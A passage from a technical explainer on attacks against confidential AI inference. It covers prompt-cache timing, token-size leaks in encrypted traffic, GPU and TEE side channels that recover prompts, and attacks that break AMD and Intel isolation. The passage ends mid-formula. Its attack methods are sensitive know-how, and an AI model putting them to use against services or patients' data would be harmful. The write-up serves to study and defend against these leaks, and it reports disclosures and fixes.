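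One probe detected 81.4% of these requests, and five probes detected 95.4%. The false-alarm rate with five probes averaged 5.6%, but this includes unrelated questions, which are easy to rule out. When the other user had asked about Alice but mentioned a different illness, the attack gave a false alarm 15.2% of the time. It is therefore better at showing that someone asked about Alice's health than at identifying her illness.

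### Tests on commercial services

Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, tested 17 commercial providers in September and October 2024. They used prompts of 5,000 random letters, so nobody else could have sent the same text by chance. One account sent a prompt, then another sent a prompt with the same first 95% and timed the response. For comparison, they also timed completely new prompts. They collected 250 times of each kind and calculated:

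D = max over t of [F₁(t) − F₂(t)]

F₁(t) is the share of repeated prompts answered within time t, and F₂(t) is the share of new prompts answered within that time. Without caching, D should be close to zero. The researchers reported caching only if a D as large as the one they measured had less than a 1 in 100 million chance of arising without it. They used a stricter limit when they ran several tests.

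The researchers found caching at 8 providers, and 7 of these shared a cache among all their customers: Azure, Deep Infra, Fireworks, Lepton, OpenAI, Perplexity and Replicate. At OpenAI and Azure, the sharing affected a model that turns text into numbers for search, and they had to send each prompt 25 times to detect it. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku shared a cache only within each customer's organisation, as the companies' documentation stated.

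The researchers told the affected providers in October 2024 and gave them at least 60 days before publishing. At least five made changes, such as ending sharing between organisations. Song, Pang and colleagues had reported their findings a month earlier and were working on a fix with SGLang's developers. By late December, the timing difference they had seen at OpenAI was no longer stable.

The audit is strong evidence that customers shared caches, but weaker evidence that anyone could read an unknown prompt. Gu, Li and colleagues could not reliably detect one extra cached token over the internet, so their attempts to recover prompts failed. They consider the Early Bird method an unlikely threat in practice because it needs many measurements per token, knowledge of likely prompts and repeated clearing of the cache. They say attacks might be easier when prompts follow a known template with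 a few private details, which is true of many hospital forms.

An attacker who already has a document can much more easily check whether a victim submitted it. In another Early Bird experiment, the attacker and the victim both used a document-summary application that the researchers had built on DeepSeek's commercial service. The attacker timed responses for 200 documents of about 12,000 to 24,000 tokens and identified the ones the victim had submitted, with 89% accuracy and a 5% false-alarm rate.

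The audit, by contrast, confirmed that DeepSeek kept a separate cache for each user and found no measurable time difference there. Song, Pang and colleagues could measure one, probably because their documents were longer. Separate caches didn't help the application's users because it sent all their documents through one DeepSeek account, so DeepSeek treated them as a single customer.

Gateways that resell access to many models could create the same problem on a larger scale. In *CacheProbe*, Fahey (2026) writes that most providers now separate caches by account or organisation. He investigates whether the gateway OpenRouter undoes this separation by sending different customers' requests under shared credentials.

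### Remedies and their cost

The table compares the main remedies. Song, Pang and colleagues measured the delay from removing personal details, but neither they nor Gu, Li and colleagues measured how much the other remedies would slow a service.

| Remedy | Effect on the leak | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Separate cache for each customer | Stops leaks between customers through this cache | Not measured; probably small, because different customers rarely send the same long text |
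| Sharing only in blocks of four or more tokens | Recovery in a simulation falls from 91.5% of tokens to 49.0% | Not measured; the researchers expect little effect |
| Delaying cached responses to look like new ones | Hides the time difference | Not measured; users lose the extra speed, but the provider still saves GPU time |
| No caching | Stops the leak completely | Loses the savings, which Anthropic puts at up to 90% of the price and 85% of the wait for long prompts |
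| Removing personal details before a semantic cache search | Hides names, addresses and similar details | About 6 milliseconds, or 4% of the time for a cached answer |

Of these measures, sharing in larger blocks protects the hospital least. It makes unknown text harder to guess, but the drug company in the example already has the whole report and would match every block.

A separate cache for each customer seems the best choice, but if the hospital uses the model through the software company's account, the provider also has to separate the software company's customers from one another. If the service is attested and its source code is available, an expert can check the caching rule in the code. On an ordinary service, outsiders have to rely on the provider's documentation or on timing tests like the audit's.

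### Topics in encrypted traffic

Someone on the hospital's Wi-Fi or at its internet provider can't send requests from the hospital's account, but can see the size and timing of its encrypted messages. This is useful because chat services usually stream an answer, sending each token or small group of tokens as the model produces it. The encryption hides the text but not its length:

size of encrypted message = size of text + constant

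If each message contained one token plus a constant 100 bytes, the tokens "Sepsis", " is" and " likely" would produce messages of 106, 103 and 107 bytes. Many phrases have the same token lengths, but a whole answer produces a long pattern of sizes and pauses, and answers on the same topic tend to have similar patterns.

In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) of Microsoft tested how well an observer could recognise a topic this way. They wrote 100 versions of a question about the legality of money laundering and sent each one 100 times to 28 commercial models, along with 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. They then trained classifiers, programs that sort data into categories, to recognise the topic from the sizes and timing of the encrypted messages. They held back 20 of the 100 versions for testing.

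The study covers ordinary commercial services and doesn't mention confidential mode. A TEE wouldn't change the result, because the observer watches the messages after they leave the TEE.

Two measures describe the results. Recall is the share of money-laundering conversations that the classifier finds, and precision is the share of its alarms that are correct. Precision depends on how rare the topic is. If there are 10,000 other conversations for each one about money laundering, then:

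precision = r / (r + 10,000 × f)

Here r is the recall and f is the share of other conversations that cause a false alarm. McDonald and Bar Or report 100% precision for 17 of the 28 models at recalls of 5%, 10% and 20%.

#### What the figures mean for a real observer

The researchers measured r and f on a smaller test and calculated the precision from them, rather than collecting 10,000 other conversations for each one on the topic. They advise caution about the result. The published percentages fit a test with about 2,340 unrelated conversations, so 100% precision means that none of these caused a false alarm. A single false alarm would have reduced precision at 20% recall to about 4.5%.

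Suppose an internet provider watches a million conversations, of which 100 are about money laundering. At 20% recall, it flags 20 of them. If the true false-alarm rate is zero, it flags nothing else. If the rate is 1 in 2,340, it also flags about 427 innocent conversations. A test of this size can't reliably distinguish between these two rates.

Even the worse result would be useful for surveillance, because it reduces a million conversations to about 450 to investigate. An observer could also wait for the same person to trigger several alarms. The classifiers improved with more training data, so a well-funded observer might do better than the researchers. But real traffic is more varied than the test traffic, and the observer has to train a classifier for each topic in advance. The study doesn't show that the classifiers would work equally well for a broader topic such as sepsis.

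Schneier on Security's *Side-Channel Attacks Against LLMs* quotes a related study of speculative decoding, in which a faster method drafts several tokens and the main model checks them together. Tokens then arrive in groups whose sizes depend on how predictable the text is. The researchers used these patterns to identify which of 50 known prompts a user had sent, where random guessing would be right 2% of the time. Their accuracy was 77.6% to 100%, depending on the method, and 24% to 99.6% when they set the models to give more varied answers. The study's abstract does not mention confidential mode.

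#### Padding, batching and dummy messages

McDonald and Bar Or tested three ways to hide the patterns. The scores below combine precision and recall across all classifier settings, and a perfect score is 100%.

| Remedy | Model tested | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding text of random length to each message | GPT-4o mini on Azure | 97.5% | 92.9% |
| Sending tokens in groups of five | GPT-4o mini at OpenAI | 98.2% | 94.8% |
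| Inserting dummy messages | GPT-4o mini at OpenAI | 98.1% | 93.3% |

These remedies worked unusually poorly for GPT-4o mini. For most of the other models in the batching test, sending tokens in groups of five or more removed most of the risk. But batching isn't always enough. Alibaba's Qwen models already sent about four tokens at a time and were still among the 17 with 100% precision. Dummy messages don't slow the answer, but they double or triple the traffic.

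The researchers think random padding probably makes the current attack impractical, even though the scores remain high. This is plausible because a small rise in false alarms matters a lot when the topic is rare. They began notifying providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI introduced defences in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October, while some other providers declined or never replied. The published results all predate these changes. iTnews' *AI providers plug metadata leak that exposed encrypted chat topics* reported no indication that anyone had used the attack outside research.

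If the hospital doesn't need streaming, it can reveal less to observers than a public chatbot does. Its sepsis model could send each answer as one message, padded to a fixed length, after a fixed delay. An observer would then learn when the hospital used the model, but little about the answer.

### Leaks through shared hardware

If each customer has a separate CVM, there is no shared serving program to leak prompts, but customers may still share hardware. NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) feature divides one GPU into partitions with their own processing units and memory. *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (Song, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reviews several earlier attacks on such partitions. One exploits the small caches of recent address lookups, which the partitions don't fully separate. Another targets MIG's partitioning of the GPU's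 data cache. Other attacks work between whole GPUs over NVLink. The review doesn't say whether any of these attacks were tested in confidential mode.

Song, Cao and colleagues found a leak between two separate GPUs without NVLink. Both GPUs exchange data with the server's main memory through the same memory controller. An attacker who rents one GPU can repeatedly time reads of their own data in main memory. These reads take slightly longer when the other GPU writes heavily to memory.

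The delay depends mainly on how many different memory pages the other GPU writes to. The IOMMU, a unit that translates the addresses a device uses, has to consult tables in main memory when it doesn't have a recent copy of an entry. Writing to many pages causes many lookups, which compete with the attacker's reads. Writing to a small area of memory at 4 gigabytes per second caused almost no delay, while writing to a large area at the same speed added 80 nanoseconds. The delay disappeared when the researchers switched off the IOMMU and returned when they switched it back on.

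The attacker can't read the other customer's data, but can estimate how long a model spends writing an answer. These estimates had a correlation of 0.99 with the true lengths in tests that controlled the length of each answer, and between 0.71 and 0.80 when the model decided when to stop. The 0.99 figure includes only runs in which the attacker could tell where each answer began and ended. In tests on three larger models, the attacker could do this in six of nine runs.

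The attacker could sometimes tell whether a model had refused a request, because refusals are often short. This worked well for one small model and less reliably for a larger one. It failed completely for Mistral-7B, which answered the forbidden questions at full length.

Several conditions limit the threat. The attack worked on models that kept part of their data in main memory and wrote to it steadily. It failed on vLLM with LMCache, a widely used combination of serving programs that writes in short bursts. The attack also needed gaps of about two seconds between requests, so a service with many simultaneous users would be a poor target.

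The researchers report no test in confidential mode. In their ordinary setup, transfers through an intermediate buffer gave no useful signal. Confidential mode also uses such a buffer, called a bounce buffer, so it might weaken the leak by accident. This is a guess, and the direct memory access planned for newer systems would remove the bounce buffer.

Two remedies worked in the tests. Placing the customers on different memory controllers reduced the added delay from 336 nanoseconds to 0.3. Making a program always use 256 mebibytes of memory, even when it needed less, reduced the attacker to guessing. The researchers didn't measure how either remedy affected a real service's speed. The hospital could add the extra memory use itself, but usually only the cloud provider can decide which customers share a memory controller.

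## What can the cloud host still observe?

The cloud host can still observe how a CVM behaves, including which memory pages it uses and in what order, and which parts of its disk it reads. The host never sees the decrypted data, but a program's behaviour often depends on its data. Two studies published in 2026 reconstructed people's prompts to language models from memory access patterns.

The host can see these patterns because it still has to run the machine. It allocates and reclaims each CVM's memory, schedules its virtual processors, and provides its disks. Its software also shares the processor's caches with the CVM. A hostile host can observe a CVM much better than another customer timing a shared service can, because it can pause the CVM at a chosen moment and take measurements while nothing else is happening.

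### Page faults

A page fault occurs when a program tries to use a page of memory that isn't available. The processor stops the program and passes control to the software that manages memory. Hypervisors need this mechanism to move pages to disk or to another machine. But a hostile hypervisor can make pages unavailable on purpose, and each fault reveals which page the program was about to use.

Researchers showed in 2015 that a host can record the order in which an Intel SGX enclave uses its memory pages by editing the page tables, and later showed the same for AMD's CVMs. Under TDX, the hypervisor can't edit the page tables for private memory, but it can request that the TDX module block or unblock a range of pages. *TDXRay*, a paper by Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues for the 2026 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, showed that these two requests are enough to record the order in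 which a CVM uses its pages. Google's 2023 review of TDX had warned of this, but its reviewers had no TDX hardware to test it on.

Only Intel can close this channel for every program at once. *Closing the Intel TDX Page Fault Side Channel* proposes removing the two requests or limiting them to shared memory. A CVM could then keep memory that the host tried to reclaim, but TDX has never guaranteed availability. Hornetz and colleagues suggest letting tenants disable the requests or mark some pages as permanent, since many CVMs never need to move while running.

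### How much one lookup reveals

A page fault doesn't show which byte a program read, only which 4-kilobyte page. For a language model, that can be enough. The model begins by fetching a row of numbers for each token from an embedding table. Suppose the sepsis model has 128,000 tokens, about as many as Llama 3.1, and each row holds 4,096 numbers of 2 bytes each. A row then takes up 8,192 bytes, or exactly two pages. If the table starts at a page boundary, no two tokens share a page, so the page identifies the token:

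log₂(128,000) ≈ 17 bits per lookup

Finding one token among 128,000 equally likely ones would normally take about 17 yes-or-no questions. A single page fault answers them all.

The simplest defence is an oblivious lookup that reads the whole table for every token and keeps only the row it needs. That means reading 128,000 × 8,192 bytes, or about 1.05 gigabytes, instead of 8 kilobytes. On a server that reads memory at 300 gigabytes per second, each lookup would take 3.5 milliseconds. Scanning the table separately for each token in a 1,000-token patient record would take 3.5 seconds, before any other computation.

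### Shared caches

Many tables have entries much smaller than a page, so page faults alone can't distinguish them. Caches give the host a finer view because they store memory in 64-byte lines.

Under TDX, the host gets only a fixed value when it reads a line of a CVM's memory, but how long the read takes depends on whether the CVM has recently used that line. The cache can't hold the same location under two encryption keys at once, so the processor must first remove the CVM's copy. Hornetz and colleagues measured about 350 clock ticks for a line the CVM hadn't used. On one of their three test chips, the read took over 150 ticks longer if the CVM had read the line, and longer still if the CVM had written to it. The host can measure this from any processor core.

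Several versions of the method were tested on an old implementation of AES that looks up values in tables. This implementation is a standard benchmark for cache attacks because it is known to leak, and OpenSSL disables it by default for the same reason. The fastest version recovered part of the first byte of the key in all 1,000 trials, taking 89 milliseconds on average.

Intel could fix the cache leak by labelling each cache line with its encryption key, so that both copies could stay in the cache. It could also make every host read of private memory take as long as an uncached read. Either change would require new hardware.

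### Recovering prompts from the tokenizer

Before a model can process a prompt, a program called the tokenizer splits the text into tokens and looks up each one's number in a dictionary. In llama.cpp, a popular program for running language models, the dictionary is a hash table. A formula converts each piece of text into a bucket number, and the program goes through the entries in that bucket until it finds a match. The entries stay in the same places in memory until the program restarts. A host that knows where each entry is can work out the words from the entries the tokenizer visits.

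Hornetz and colleagues combined page faults with cache measurements to do this. They used 500 questions from a public collection and let the CVM process each one only once. The tokenizer looks up many fragments besides the final tokens, so the researchers had another language model pick out the original prompt. They scored each result by:

similarity = 1 − d / max(|P|, |P′|)

- P is the original prompt and P′ is the recovered one. |P| and |P′| are their lengths in characters.
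- d is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one into the other.

The average was 91.5% for Llama 3.2 and 94.2% for Gemma 3. The attack recovered 287 of the 500 prompts perfectly for Llama and 316 for Gemma.

Recovered text can have a high similarity score and still contain an important error. If the host recovered "lactate 4.6" as "lactate 4.5", the similarity would be 91%. But the attack often recovered exact details too. In a second test with 500 invented personal profiles, it recovered the full credit card details in 79.2% of cases for Llama and 93.6% for Gemma, and US Social Security numbers in 90.8% and 99.8%, respectively.

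These tests assumed the host had already found the dictionary entries in memory. To find them, the researchers sent the model thousands of their own prompts and watched which memory pages it used. This took about six hours for Llama 3.2 and slowed the model about tenfold. The host needs the model's vocabulary but not its weights, and customised models usually keep the vocabulary of the public model they are based on. This preparation would be much harder for the host if the sepsis model accepted requests only from hospital staff.

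The test CVM had one virtual processor and ran a server program built for the experiment, so the results don't show how well the attack would work on a busy service that handles many prompts at once.

### Storage requests and skipped neurons

The host provides the CVM's disk, so it can see which sectors the CVM requests even if they are encrypted. Ordinary disk encryption hides the data but leaves it in the same order. If the disk holds a public model, the host can tell which part of the model the CVM is loading. It can also see when the CVM needs new pages of memory.

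In *SparSEEty*, Jo, Park and colleagues (2026) combined these signals with page faults to find where particular weights were stored in a CVM's private memory. They studied serving programs that save time by skipping some weights. A layer of a language model contains thousands of neurons, small units that each produce one number. For a given token, many of these numbers may be zero. Multiplying by zero adds nothing to the result, so a program such as PowerInfer doesn't read the weights that would be multiplied by those zeros.

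The weights skipped for an inactive neuron take up 6 to 8 kilobytes, more than a memory page, so page faults can show which neurons were active for each token. Fifteen neurons have 2¹⁵, or 32,768, possible activity patterns, enough in theory to distinguish every token in a vocabulary of 32,000. In practice, different tokens often produce the same pattern, so the researchers watched up to 100 neurons in the first layer, choosing the ones that revealed the most. They also ran their own copy of the model to predict likely next tokens, and accepted the likeliest one that matched the pattern.

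The researchers tested five models with about 7 to 8 billion weights on five collections of text, one of them medical. They measured accuracy with BLEU, which scores how many short word sequences two texts share, with 1 meaning a perfect match. With 100 neurons, the scores were above 0.95 for both prompts and responses. The monitoring slowed the models by 3.7% to 7.2%, which a tenant might not notice. Monitoring every neuron in the first layer would have slowed them by 33% to 114%.

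With fewer neurons, some errors were hard to spot. In one example with 40 neurons, "19 April 1984" came out as "19 April 2001". The method chooses likely words, so a mistake can look as natural as the correct text. A host spying on patient records might recover the general story but get some dates wrong.

#### The attacker's assumptions

| | TDXRay | SparSEEty |
|---|---|---|
| What the host watches | Dictionary lookups in the tokenizer | Which neurons' weights the program reads |
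| What the tests recovered | Prompts | Prompts and responses |
| Where the model ran | CPU | CPU, with half the neurons out of view in one test |
| What the attacker needs | The vocabulary, and a way to send prompts | The base model's weights, and a server that skips inactive neurons |
| Would running the whole model on a GPU stop it? | Probably not, if the tokenizer stays on the CPU | Yes |

SparSEEty assumes CPU inference, which is reasonable for a small service, since Chrapek and colleagues found that a confidential CPU can be cheaper than a confidential GPU for small loads. It also requires a server that skips neurons, which is more restrictive. Two of the five models don't naturally produce many zeros, so the researchers changed PowerInfer to treat the smallest half of the values as zero. Jo and colleagues also assume that the service already hides its embedding lookups.

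Knowing the base model was enough to recover the text, even when the tenant had customised the model. The researchers added small private adapters (extra weights trained for a particular task) and tried to recover the text without using them. Four models still scored at least 0.98 with 200 neurons, and the fifth scored 0.91 with 400.

When a GPU handles part of the model, the result depends heavily on the model. The researchers had the GPU handle the half of the neurons that were active most often, so the host could observe only the other half. For three of the five models, 50 of the observable neurons were enough for a perfect score. The fourth scored 0.90 with 400 neurons, but the fifth, OPT-6.7b, scored only 0.03.

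Neither study observed a model's calculations inside a GPU. On their project's website, Hornetz and colleagues say that a confidential GPU offers no protection against their attack because tokenization runs on the CPU. The argument is sound for prompts, but they didn't test it with a GPU. SparSEEty would fail against a model that ran entirely on a GPU, but GPUs could still have similar leaks.

A tenant can stop SparSEEty by turning off the skipping, but that loses a speedup of up to two times. It could instead shuffle the order of the weights and encrypt the file, so the host wouldn't know which neuron was which. This sacrifices less speed but is less secure, because a host that could send its own prompts might work out the new order.

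### Interrupting a program after every instruction

The host can set a timer to interrupt a CVM. If the timer is short enough, the CVM completes only one instruction before each interruption. This technique, called single-stepping, lets the host count the instructions between two page faults. If the sepsis program executed 12 instructions when it raised an alert and 10 when it didn't, the count would reveal whether it had raised one, even though the difference in time would be far too small to measure reliably.

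Intel built a defence against single-stepping into TDX, and *TDXdown* (Wilke, Sieck and Eisenbarth, 2024) describes the original version. After each interruption, the TDX module checked how far the CVM had moved through its code and how many clock ticks had passed. If the CVM had moved too little and fewer than 4,096 ticks had passed, the module treated the interruption as possible single-stepping. It then ran a random number of further CVM instructions, from 1 to 32, before returning control to the hypervisor.

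The researchers defeated this defence in two ways. In one attack, they slowed the processor so that even a single instruction seemed to take a normal amount of time, and the module didn't react. In the other, StumbleStepping, they let the module react and counted the extra instructions from the traces it left in the cache.

Researchers used these methods to extract ECDSA signing keys from wolfSSL and OpenSSL, two widely used encryption libraries. ECDSA needs a new secret random number for every signature, and an attacker who learns a little about enough of these numbers can calculate the key. If the key belonged to a CVM's TLS certificate, the host could use it in a relay attack on attested TLS.

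The researchers reported both attacks to Intel in October 2023. A year later, Intel's *TDXDown* (2024) announced an improved defence in version 1.5.06 of the TDX module and rated the flaw 2.5 out of 10 for severity. The new version counts the instructions a CVM has executed instead of relying on elapsed time. Intel did not fix StumbleStepping, which it considers outside the scope of the defence.

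In *TDXploit* (August 2025), Rauscher, Wilke and colleagues defeated the improved defence against single-stepping. The TDX module still ran a random number of extra instructions, but CVMs on the same processor core shared the state of the random-number generator. An attacker with a CVM on that core could work out that state and predict the next number. Single-stepping then worked with over 99.99% accuracy, which was higher than with no defence. The researchers combined single-stepping with a new cache attack to recover the secret behind a user's one-time login codes from a single run.

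TDXploit takes 3.7 milliseconds to step through each instruction, so a million instructions would take over an hour. It is therefore useful only for short pieces of code, such as a signing routine. Hornetz and colleagues point out that a program with a time limit could easily detect it.

TDXploit also reports that Intel planned a fix. In the month the paper appeared, Intel (2025) published an advisory, again rated low severity, about a predictable seed in the random-number generator of some TDX firmware. This may be the same weakness, but the advisory's description of the flaw doesn't name an attack.

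AMD's CVMs have the same problem. Wilke, in a doctoral dissertation, shows that SEV-SNP is vulnerable to single-stepping too.

### Changes in the ciphertext

On AMD chips without ciphertext hiding, the host can also read a CVM's encrypted memory. Because of the weakness in AES-XTS, it can see when a value changes and when it changes back.

Suppose the sepsis program writes a 1 for each patient who needs an alert and a 0 for each one who doesn't, always in the same 16-byte block. If nothing else in the block changes, the host sees only two different ciphertexts. Here they begin with 7f and c2:

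| Patient | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value written | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Ciphertext begins | 7f | 7f | c2 | 7f | 7f | c2 |

Most patients don't have sepsis, so the rarer ciphertext is probably the alert. The host has learned all six results without the key. In this example, the program already executes the same instructions and uses the same addresses for every patient, so that precaution doesn't prevent the leak.

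*CipherSteal*, published by Yuan and colleagues in 2025, applied this principle to neural networks. Changes in ciphertext reveal only part of what a network is processing, so the researchers trained a model to reconstruct the rest and recovered recognisable images and video frames. For text, Jo and colleagues cite a study by Yan and others that inferred part of a user's prompt by combining ciphertexts with the host's ability to move a CVM's pages in memory.

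AMD's remedy is Ciphertext Hiding, a setting on fifth-generation and later EPYC server chips that stops the host's software from reading the ciphertext. The hospital should require this setting in the CVM's policy and check it in the attestation report, because a chip can support the feature without having it turned on. Ciphertext Hiding doesn't stop someone from recording ciphertext on the memory wiring, and it doesn't change what the host can learn from page faults or caches.

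On older AMD chips, the program has to protect itself. It could store a counter next to each sensitive value and increase the counter with every write, so that the whole block encrypts differently each time. This takes extra memory, and the developer has to find every place where the program stores something sensitive.

### Whose job is it to prevent these leaks?

Intel and AMD leave software developers to mitigate most of these leaks. AMD's *TDXRay* (2026) classes the techniques in that study as "already known, documented, and out-of-scope" and reports no new vulnerability in AMD products. It advises developers to use constant-time algorithms and avoid memory accesses that depend on secrets. Constant-time code follows the same path and uses the same addresses whatever the secret is. Intel's *TDXRay* (2026) likewise states that developers can mitigate the attack in software inside the TEE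 by following Intel's guidance.

There is a reasonable case for this policy. Processors are fast partly because programs share caches, and developers can identify which of a program's values are secret, while a chip can't. Intel also argued in its response to TDXdown that the flaws in the encryption libraries existed independently of TDX and might be exploitable elsewhere.

Hornetz and colleagues reply that developers "lack practical, general-purpose tools to assess (let alone mitigate) leakage". TDXdown supports their claim. Specialists who know about side channels wrote wolfSSL and OpenSSL, and both still leaked. Earlier researchers had noticed the wolfSSL leak but thought nobody could exploit it. wolfSSL's developers fixed it after TDXdown showed otherwise.

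An AI service is much harder to check than an encryption library. It combines a tokenizer, a serving program and many other libraries, whose developers mostly had no reason to defend against the host. The sepsis model's supplier probably didn't write any of them. Developers can measure leaks on TDX with the tracing software that Hornetz and colleagues have published, but someone still has to rewrite the code that leaks.

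The vendors' advice is therefore realistic for a small program that handles keys, but not yet for a complete AI service. It is least justified for page faults, because Intel could close that channel for every program by restricting two requests that many CVMs don't need.

A tenant could run a monitor inside the CVM that looks for unusual numbers of page faults or cache misses. It would probably detect the preparation for TDXRay, which makes the model run ten times slower. SparSEEty's slowdown of a few percent would be much easier to miss.

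### The price of hiding the lookups

Tokenizers are a good test of whether developers can fix these leaks without slowing the system too much. Hornetz and colleagues replaced the dictionary with an oblivious one, and each lookup took 53 to 369 times as long. They considered this acceptable for short prompts because a lookup still took only microseconds, much less time than running the model.

Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *OTRO*, reached a less favourable conclusion than Hornetz and colleagues, who had timed only the dictionary lookups, on a desktop processor. Lee, Wang and colleagues tested a complete service, with the tokenizer in a TDX CVM and the model on an H100, and found that the same kind of dictionary made users wait 3.1 times as long for the first word on average. A GPU processes a prompt so quickly that a slow tokenizer can account for most of the wait.

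OTRO makes the lookups faster with an older technique called square-root oblivious RAM. It stores the dictionary in a secret random order. The first time a token appears, the program reads its entry and saves a copy in a small list, which it scans in full before every lookup. If the token is already in the list, the program reads an unused dummy entry instead, so the host always sees one read from a new, random-looking place.

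The dummies eventually run out, and the program has to shuffle the dictionary again. The shuffling raised the tokenizer's running time from 3.6 times that of an unprotected one to 114 times.

Lee and colleagues' solution relies on a tokenizer's dictionary never changing. OTRO keeps 26 to 40 copies of the dictionary in different orders and reshuffles the used ones while others handle lookups. It also splits long prompts into chunks, so the GPU can start on one chunk while the CPU tokenizes the next.

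| Measurement | OTRO compared with an unprotected tokenizer |
|---|---|
| Wait for the first word, 2,000-word prompt | 1.8 to 2.1 times as long |
| Wait for the first word, 100,000-word prompt | 2.4% to 4.1% shorter |
| Wait for the first word, Gemma 3 4B, prompts over 16,000 words | 1.4 to 1.9 times as long |
| Requests per second, Llama 3.1 8B | Within 2% |
| Extra memory for the tokenizer | About 1.2 to 2.4 gigabytes, more during reshuffling |

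The first two rows cover Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Gemma 3 12B. OTRO could beat the unprotected tokenizer on very long prompts only because it overlaps the CPU's work with the GPU's, which an ordinary service could also do. The 4-billion-parameter Gemma model did worse because the GPU processes its prompts faster than the CPU can reshuffle the copies. For short prompts, the relative delay is large, but the total wait is only about a quarter of a second, which a hospital could easily accept.

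OTRO doesn't hide the length of a prompt. Lee and colleagues measured how much this reveals using 20,000 real prompts, assuming that the host had the full list and wanted to identify the one a user had sent. Length in bytes alone narrowed the choice to about 46 prompts on average, and to only about two for prompts over 500 bytes, because few long prompts have exactly the same length. Knowing the number of lookups as well would have reduced the average to about three, but OTRO adds dummy lookups that almost completely remove this extra information.

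OTRO also covers only the conversion between text and tokens, so it wouldn't stop SparSEEty. OTRO's code still contains one branch that depends on the data, which a host able to count instructions might exploit. Lee and colleagues say that developers could remove this branch. The hospital can hide the exact lengths of its records by padding them to a few standard sizes before encrypting them, though this creates some extra work for the model.

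## How has the isolation been broken outright?

Researchers have broken the isolation of AMD and Intel TEEs by gaining direct access to protected memory, by changing what a protected program does, and by stealing the keys behind attestation. These attacks are more serious than side channels, which let the host infer something about the hospital's records from page faults or timing. Developers can often close a side channel by rewriting their code. Careful code doesn't help against a host that can read all of a CVM's memory, or one that can use a stolen attestation key to forge attestation without running a CVM.

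Many of the recent software attacks target AMD's SEV-SNP, partly because it is easier to study. Schlüter, Wech and Shinde write in *FABRICKED* that they also considered Intel, but that Intel's checks on the machine's configuration are proprietary and undocumented. AMD has published much of the relevant source code. The longer list of AMD flaws is therefore weak evidence that Intel's design is safer.

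### Fabricked and the uninitialised table

An AMD server processor consists of several smaller chips joined by an interconnect called the Infinity Fabric, which carries each request either to memory or to a device such as a network card. It follows routing rules set at startup. AMD's security co-processor sets the rules for memory, and the motherboard's startup firmware sets the rules for devices. SEV-SNP is supposed to stay secure even if that firmware is malicious.

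The Fabricked attacker controls the hypervisor and the startup firmware but never touches the machine. Two of AMD's assumptions failed:

- The startup firmware is meant to ask the co-processor to lock the routing rules before the operating system starts. The co-processor didn't check that this had happened, so malicious firmware could leave the rules open.
- The co-processor's own requests to memory should follow the memory rules. In fact they follow the device rules first, so a false device rule can divert them.

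The researchers diverted the writes that set up the reverse map table, AMD's record of who owns each page. The writes never took effect, but the startup process reported success, and the table kept whatever the host had put there. Normally, the table's first entries mark its own pages as closed to the host. Without those entries, the host could rewrite the table and then alter the page where the co-processor keeps a CVM's settings.

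That page is encrypted, but only the reverse map table protects it from changes. The researchers overwrote the page to switch on debugging in a CVM that had already passed attestation, which let the host read and write all of the CVM's memory. The host couldn't choose the decrypted value, so each attempt had a 50% chance of success. Over 1,006 trials, the attack took an average of 1.97 attempts and 1.59 milliseconds. The CVM couldn't detect the failed attempts.

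They also replaced the measurement of a modified CVM with that of an approved one, and succeeded every time, so the co-processor signed a report describing the wrong program. In the hospital's case, the host could run a version of the sepsis program that copied out every record, and the hospital's verifier would see a genuine signature over an approved measurement.

Schlüter and colleagues tested one Zen 5 server chip, AMD's newest generation at the time. They had no suitable motherboard for Zen 3 or Zen 4 and didn't try the attack in a commercial cloud. They told AMD in August 2025, and the flaw became CVE-2025-54510. Their proposed fix is for the co-processor to check the lock, or set it itself, and then recheck where everything is in memory. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, write that AMD has issued firmware and microcode updates for a group of attacks that appears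 to include Fabricked. (Microcode is low-level code inside the processor that the manufacturer can update.)

### BREAKFAST and the borrowed privilege

Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde, from the same laboratory at ETH Zurich, then found a second way to abuse the interconnect. Their paper, *BREAKFAST*, describes how AMD ranks the parts of the chip from 0, the most trusted, to 7. The co-processor has rank 0. The hypervisor has rank 7, so it is not trusted enough to change the chip's most sensitive internal controls.

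But the hypervisor can choose the addresses at which some internal devices respond, and it can have the co-processor do routine jobs on a CVM's memory. The researchers made a device's addresses overlap with the memory addresses used in such a job. The co-processor then wrote to the device instead of to memory, and the device accepted the write because of the co-processor's privileges. Security researchers call this a confused deputy attack, because a trusted component uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it.

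The researchers used these writes to turn off the checks that keep devices, such as network cards, out of CVM memory. A device under the host's control could then read and alter that memory directly. On both Zen 4 and Zen 5 chips, they also forged attestation and enabled debugging. These attacks succeeded every time, took 1 to 25 milliseconds, and required no prior knowledge of the victim.

Giersfeld and colleagues reported the problem on 26 September 2025, and AMD issued CVE-2025-61971 and CVE-2025-61972. The researchers propose specific repairs as a stopgap but argue for deeper changes to address two weaknesses. The co-processor used its highest rank even for requests that didn't need it, and the hypervisor could place a device's addresses on top of ordinary memory. If AMD leaves either weakness in place, someone may find another device to target.

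### StackWarp and the shifted pointer

StackWarp lets the host cause errors of its choosing in the tenant's program, without giving the host a direct view of memory. A program keeps temporary values on a stack, along with the addresses it should return to after each subroutine. A register called the stack pointer marks the current position. If the pointer moves unexpectedly, the program may read the wrong value or return to the wrong place.

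In *StackWarp*, Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues exploited simultaneous multithreading, a feature that lets one processor core run two programs at once. AMD's cores have an undocumented setting that turns an optimisation for stack operations on or off. The hypervisor could change this setting from one half of a core while a CVM ran on the other half. The two halves didn't synchronise properly, so the CVM's stack pointer shifted by an amount the host chose, up to 640 bytes at a time.

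The researchers used this to log in through OpenSSH without the right password, to gain administrator rights inside a CVM, and to run their own code in its kernel. In a fourth attack, a single faulty signature revealed an RSA private key. RSA software often saves time by calculating a signature in two halves, one for each of the secret primes p and q whose product is the public number N. If the shift spoils only the half for q, then:

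gcd(sᵉ − m, N) = p

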